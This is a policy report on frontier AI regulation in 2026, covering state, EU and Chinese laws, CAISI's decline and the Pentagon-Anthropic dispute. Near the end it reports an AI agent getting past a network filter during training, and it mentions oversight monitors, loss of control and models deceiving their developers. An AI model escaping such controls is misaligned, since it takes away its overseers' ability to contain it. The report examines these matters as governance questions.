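New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could then have argued that a 30 percent chance of success for novices was unreasonable, even if the company's framework allowed it. Courts would have helped decide, case by case, how much risk was tolerable.

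The final version has no such ban. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, so a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The ban was vague and would have been hard for developers to apply before a release, since nobody has agreed on what counts as unreasonable, but it was the only part of these laws that concerned the danger of the model itself.

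### What New York and Illinois add

New York's new office can write rules to implement the act, and the large developers will pay its costs. It can consider requiring developers to report and publish more, such as information about what happened after an incident. Over time it could learn much more than California's officials do, but the act does not clearly let it set capability thresholds of its own.

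The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but it gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about what its models can do. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of its share of the office's costs. Illinois will require a similar statement from the same date.

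Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of working with people who know frontier model safety, and gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and take no copies.

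The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and officials who ask for access still get a version with redactions.

An audit like this could catch a company that promised ten tests and ran six, which outsiders would be unlikely to discover from its published summaries. It would not catch the lenient company, because that company ran every test it had promised. The act provides for the auditor to recommend better ways of complying, but does not mention recommending a lower limit.

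### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The organisations may charge the companies market rates.

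No developer has to use a certifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft would have given developers a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone injured by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature removed that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the law's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. The change prevents companies from buying near-immunity from a friendly certifier, but it also gives them less reason to pay for an audit.

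AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells an AI audit for compliance with state law. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or carry out these audits. The agency can remove auditors from the register or refer them to the attorney general for violations. Registered auditors must stay independent, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop an auditor from going easy on a future employer.

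Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, and California's register may not open for another year. The first compulsory audits will therefore probably start before California has designated or registered anyone.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Every provider of a general-purpose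 model must publish a summary of its training data, whatever the model's risk, although open-source models are exempt from some other duties.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among its signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework, state what level of risk they accept, and send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must always examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They publish summaries only when this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the AI Office receives more information than the public does.

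The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the company must report it within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

So far this resembles the American design, because the company still writes the first version of its own limits. But the Act also requires the company to reduce systemic risk, and a company can follow its framework perfectly and still fail to do that. If the lenient company offered its model in Europe, the AI Office could respond in several steps.

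1. It could demand documents and information. Refusing such a request can bring a fine on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.
2. If the answers were not enough, it could evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If the evaluation gave serious grounds for concern, the Commission could require better safeguards, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
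4. It could also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion.

This is a real public veto, but it usually works only after a model is released. A developer does not need permission to release a model in the EU, and the model may have been on sale for months before an evaluation is finished. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

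Until this August, the Commission mostly had to rely on companies' goodwill. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic, for instance, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the August date for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the AI Office to start with safety and security problems common to all providers.

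Since then, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a market restriction against any frontier developer. It may have sent confidential requests for information, and four months is a short time for a case against a large company. But nobody yet knows how the Commission would act if a leading developer resisted.

### China's test before launch

China requires a check before some generative AI services reach the public. Its interim measures have applied since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, the filing works as permission to launch.

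Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must put at least 1,000 questions from a test bank to its model, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. So Chinese officials decide how much failure is tolerable, which no American state does. But the listed harms are mostly about content, from challenges to the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to help with a weapon in ways the questions didn't test. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment.

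### Where each task now sits

None of these laws makes developers compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The American penalties go to the state, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no right for private citizens to sue, though it leaves other liability law in place.

The table below shows the furthest transfer that each law allows, using the four degrees of transfer. The Illinois column describes the position from 2028, when auditors will verify only that a company has followed its own rules. The European column lists powers that the Commission has barely begun to use, and the Chinese column applies mainly to harmful content. California's voluntary verification scheme does not change the California column, and the table omits federal action.

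| Task | California | New York | Illinois | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the tolerable risk | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | Public veto | Direct public control |
| Measuring capability | Disclosure | Disclosure | Outside verification | Direct public control | Not transferred |
| Judging safeguards | Disclosure | Disclosure | Outside verification | Public veto | Public veto |
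| Permitting or stopping a model | Disclosure | Disclosure | Outside verification | Public veto, usually after release | Public veto, before public launch |
| Securing the weights | Disclosure | Disclosure | Outside verification | Public veto | Not transferred |
| Detecting and reporting incidents | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Paying for harm | Not transferred | Not transferred | Not transferred | Not transferred | Not transferred |

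## Do governments have the knowledge and staff to take over?

An authority gets little from the power to examine AI models if it doesn't know how to examine them. The EU's AI Office can now run its own evaluations, and officials in California receive summaries of companies' internal assessments, but officials still need to be able to recognise a weak test or notice a missing one. In the United States, that expertise is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can compel a developer to do anything.

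### What an evaluator needs

A public evaluator needs six things, and no single organisation has them all.

| What the evaluator needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The model before release, including a version without safeguards | Only the developer |
| Staff who know how to draw out a model's abilities | Mostly developers |
| Enough computing power to repeat tests many times | Mostly developers |
| Facilities cleared for classified work | Mostly governments |
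| Classified knowledge of weapons and attackers | Only governments |
| Agreed test methods | Nobody |

Testing a model without its safeguards matters because the finished version refuses to help with a weapon. Tests of the finished version mostly measure how well the refusals work, and reveal little about what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

Computing power matters because some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model breaks into a practice network once in every 100 attempts, an institute that has enough computing power for only 20 attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing no break-in. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to 5 percent. A criminal group with a stolen copy of the model could keep trying for months.

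Governments have knowledge that the companies can't buy, such as the steps at which real weapons programmes have failed. Without it, a tester can't easily tell which of a model's answers are alarming. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing among the government's unique strengths. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) agrees that these strengths are real. But she points out that using them to test models would take security clearances, data-sharing arrangements and cooperation between agencies that don't yet exist in usable form. She thinks solving these problems may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

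Test methods are the weakest part. According to Khan, even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Ordinary tasks are difficult to test too. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the final booking is correct, so an agent can pass after making a huge mistake along the way. Testers will find the mistake only if they examine every step.

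### Two institutes with very different budgets

President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. He also made the office, which tests companies' products, the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

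FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan to CAISI's budget, for a total of $15 million, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The two estimates are close enough to trust that UK AISI's budget is several times CAISI's.

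| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Small; no reliable public count | More than three times as many as CAISI |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None of its own, though its work feeds into other regulators' rules |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | By the developers' consent |

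The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts CAISI's staff at "fewer than 200" without citing a source. The true number must be much lower, since a $10 million budget split among 200 people would provide only $50,000 each and leave nothing for computers.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more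 than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

These terms are generous, but a company can withdraw whenever it likes. As The Next Web points out, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April it hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had left Anthropic, given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to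 be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Steps Down*).

In the meantime, CAISI stopped publishing its findings. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials asked it to stop while they implemented the president's June executive order, which assigned classified cyber testing to other agencies. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that the White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. At the end of June, a Republican senator wrote to Cairncross about the halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

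Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who writes Hyperdimensional, gave a bleaker account that month. He wrote that senior officials had fired the new director within days, and that the remaining staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model under a stop-work order that kept them from even communicating with other agencies.

Established reporting confirms the dismissal, although formally the White House asked Burns to resign. It does not confirm the stop-work order. The Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, and only its public work had stopped. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer much the same in July. The reporters may have missed a shorter interruption, but the claim that CAISI was shut down for much of the crisis looks wrong.

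In October the administration planned to have three of the office's senior officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a September order, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. None of this appears to have changed by early December.

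Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others saw a chance for CAISI to gain prominence and money. Both could happen, and CAISI needed more influence over the decisions made in 2026.

### What the tests have changed

UK AISI has a better public record than CAISI. Developers usually publish a system card with each frontier model, describing how they built and tested it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It also reports that UK AISI routinely finds problems that other government agencies miss.

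This comparison is a little unfair to CAISI. The companies wrote the cards and chose what to include, and CAISI may have reported classified findings that nobody could publish. But CAISI can no longer publish, so it can't show that it found anything.

A developer that learns of a vulnerability can fix it and still release the model on the planned date. Helping developers make such fixes may be the most useful thing a voluntary tester can do, and NIST counts "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. Examples of either institute's tests stopping a release are much harder to find. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the administration restricted Mythos and Fable in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members,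 White House staff and business leaders fought over. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

So the government had some of the expertise it needed and mostly didn't use it. More staff would not have solved that problem.

### Can a government keep up?

Ball believes a government agency is the wrong body to audit developers, even if everyone listens to it. The people who can do the work would expect salaries far above government pay scales. They would also need to buy large amounts of computing power quickly and change their methods often, and he notes the law prevents many agencies from working that way. Writing in June, he thought a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September.

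The complaint about pay is hard to dispute. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. If each of them cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computers.

Ball has an interest in the conclusion, because he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the kind of private auditors he prefers. UK AISI is also a good reason to doubt that the obstacles are insurmountable. It is a government body too, and the leading developers include its findings in their documents. It differs from CAISI most clearly in money, staff and standing within the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

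Washington could buy some of the same capacity. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require. $100 million is about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public in November.

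The small number of developers also helps. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies and argues that, with so few, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. CAISI has completed 40 evaluations since 2024, or one or two a month, which suggests that it can at least handle the volume. But five developers can produce many models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks this autumn, and a quick look at each would not include the hundreds of repeated attempts needed to find a rare failure.

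The time evaluators get therefore matters as much as their number. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that such a rule would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up. If three developers wanted to release models in the same month, an understaffed office might finish one evaluation and miss the other two deadlines.

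To get around the pay problem, Kratsios suggests "tours of duty", in which specialists work for the government for a few years and then leave. This can work. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend. In September 2025 UK AISI instead appointed an interim director with a government background, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. But Burns made considerable personal sacrifices to accept exactly this kind of job and lost it in four days because of his previous employer. Anyone at a frontier company considering a tour of duty now has to allow for that risk.

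The US government could instead rely on its security agencies, which already have clearances and secure buildings. The June order did this for classified cyber tests, assigning them to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration. The NSA knows a great deal about hackers, but it isn't necessarily expert in biological weapons or in models that deceive their developers.

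The most serious of these objections is that the science is immature, but this applies to companies as well. If nobody can measure loss of control, a developer that declares its model controllable is also guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's test results, but it doesn't justify a government leaving the testing to the company.

### How honest tests can mislead a regulator

A regulator that learns about models from the companies that make them can end up with a flattering picture even if everyone is honest.

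Suppose a new model could help an attacker in ten ways, and the developer's specialists have thought of six. They write tests for those six, improve the safeguards until the model passes, and offer the tests to a public institute. The institute has three weeks and no better tests, so it runs the developer's tests with its own staff on its own computers. The model passes again. The institute truthfully reports that it has independently confirmed the company's results, but neither has learned anything about the other four. An official who reads both reports will probably feel more confident than the evidence justifies.

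The terms of access can also make a model look safer than it is. A company may have good reasons to provide a model only two weeks before release, or to limit how many questions testers can ask. Perhaps the final version wasn't ready, or the company needed its computers for something else. But these limits make testers less likely to discover what the model can do or to get past its safeguards. The resulting errors don't cancel out over many evaluations, because nearly all of them make models look safer.

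When access is voluntary, a company that loses money over a false alarm has good reason to choose a different tester next time. Officials who want to keep their access may therefore report only what they can prove, and leave out a worrying result based on only a few attempts. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a cyber law expert warned that voluntary collaboration might be at risk if Anthropic believed the government was acting on inaccurate tests. Anthropic would have a fair complaint if the tests were inaccurate, but the threat of losing access would also deter evaluators from reporting accurate results.

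OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of the missing test methods together with the companies. That would be quick, because the companies have the models and most of the people who understand them. Khan calls this collaboration a design choice, not a necessity, since the government could acquire the access, methods and staff to evaluate models by itself. She also warns that the most technically capable party will keep influencing any body that can freely revise its own standards. In this field, that party is usually a developer. For binding rules, she recommends the usual procedures of American administrative law, under which an agency must invite public comments and give reasons for each change.

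Hiring more outside testers doesn't remove the problem if the companies select them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given what UK AISI has found, but UK AISI can examine unreleased models only because the companies let it.

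A public institute can reduce the bias by writing some tests that the developer never sees and spending part of its time looking for dangers missing from the company's list. A legal right to access the model, like the one the EU's AI Office now has, would let the institute ask for more time without worrying that the company won't invite it back. Publishing its findings also helps, even with sensitive details removed. If CAISI published its methods and results beside a company's system card, outside researchers could see where the two had used the same tests and which dangers neither had examined. CAISI's reports stopped in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

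## What happened when Washington intervened without a dedicated law?

In June 2026, the month CAISI stopped publishing, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Congress had passed no law on frontier models that gave officials either power. Over the year, they used the tools they had, including procurement law, export controls, an executive order, a private request and a one-page pledge.

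| Intervention in 2026 | Legal authority | Reason given | Effect | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, 27 February to 3 March | Two procurement laws | Anthropic's limits on use could make military operations fail | Bars Anthropic from defence contracts | A judge struck down one designation and an appeals court upheld the other |
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Cyber risks from advanced AI | Sets up voluntary tests before release | In force |
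| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | National security | Both models go offline for everyone | Ended on 30 June |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | None (a request) | Possible security threats | Only vetted partners get the model | Ended when the administration approved a wider release |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None (a voluntary pledge) | Growing concern about safety | Six companies promise four layers of checks | No legal force |

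### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The year's first intervention targeted safety limits that the government wanted removed. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or stop it from breaking the terms, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For a long time the Pentagon didn't regard the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025.

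That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the military move to another supplier.

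On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the second implies that the military can't do without Claude.

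Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations, under two laws, on 3 March.

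Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made the government's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He thought the risk had grown because the company insisted on limits stricter than the law and had become hostile in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

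The government had a serious argument that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, and that soldiers can't depend on a tool that might refuse an order in battle. But a contract clause can't make a model stop working. Refusals come mainly from training and added safeguards, and other frontier developers build refusals into their models too. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

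### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures within weeks and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and no technical way for it to do so. Claude does not change once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

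Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had argued the point only in passing.

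Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the other law still stood, and Michael announced that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that manipulation did not have to be malicious. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also worried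 that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not reject Lin's reading of the law in her own case. Since the two laws use different words, a company with no bad intentions can be a supply-chain risk under one but not the other. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought both laws required malice.

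The courts disagreed more directly about the facts. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The record in Lin's case describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and she noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court saw no causal link between those statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Its judges had already written that the impetus was Anthropic's refusal in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

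Lin's account fits the timing better. Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal determination, and the government kept discussing Mythos with the company it had just called a threat. The appeals court gave more weight to urgency, because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. In April it was also reluctant to manage the military's purchases during a conflict when the company faced, in the court's words, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

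The ruling lets the Pentagon require contractors to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, and to stop using them if told to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the reasoning could apply far beyond AI. For example, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The argument overstates the danger for a company that sells little to the government or its contractors. But frontier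 developers already lose sales through restraint, and the designation increased those losses for the company that had kept its limits.

On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing because it saw no broadly important legal question in the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

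The dispute suggests that moving a safety decision to the government doesn't necessarily make it more cautious. Anthropic had decided that two uses of its model were too risky, and the Pentagon claimed the authority to make that decision so that it could remove the limits.

### An order for voluntary tests

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it can't create new duties for companies unless an existing law allows it. This order's aims included protecting government and private computer systems and reducing burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

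PPC Land describes four main parts of the order: a cybersecurity clearinghouse, new instructions for defending federal systems, more hiring for AI skills, and a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. The order also contained a clause against mandatory licensing, so on paper a developer could decline the review and release its model anyway.

This was still a large change of direction. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed requirements on developers. Seventeen months later he brought back a government review, this time a voluntary one.

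Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Supporting it committed them to little as long as the tests were voluntary. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional argued that the programme would really be involuntary licensing, whatever the text said, and some evidence for his view emerged within ten days.

### Eighteen days of export controls

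On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it had no reliable way to block only foreign nationals. Suppose a company in Chicago has 2,000 employees who use Fable 5 through one corporate account, and 150 of them are foreign nationals. Anthropic can see the account, but not who is typing or what passport they hold. If it can't reliably exclude those 150 people, the only safe way to obey is to cut off all 2,000.

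The government cited national security risks. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to CNA. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

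His use of "approve" is striking because no American statute required a developer to get approval for a frontier model, and the president's order, issued ten days earlier, had a clause against mandatory licensing. The directive still worked like a government veto, since Anthropic could sell Fable 5 again only once officials were satisfied.

The directive was also an odd choice, because export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign powers, not from dangerous Americans. If officials feared that criminals anywhere might misuse the model, the directive protected against American criminals only because Anthropic could not cut off foreign nationals alone. It also stopped customers from using the models without making the weights on Anthropic's servers any harder to steal.

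### A request to OpenAI

In the second half of June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed the full public launch and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

A request has no legal force, so OpenAI could have refused. But it had just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose three weeks of sales by agreeing, and thought that refusing carried a 50 percent chance of a directive that would keep GPT-5.6 offline for eight weeks. The expected loss from refusing would be four weeks of sales, so OpenAI would do better to agree, even if the government made no threat and OpenAI thought the request was unjustified.

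The administration later approved GPT-5.6 for wider release. By early August it had also reportedly settled the details of the voluntary programme, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would accept testing up to 30 days before a public release. The programme is more orderly than a directive issued overnight, but it came after the June decisions, and developers still take part knowing what the government can do if they don't.

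### Four layers of self-policing

In September the administration moved towards trusting companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. These layers are supposed to work together when, for example, an agent gets past a network filter during training, as one did at OpenAI nine days before the signing.

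1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The network filter belongs here.
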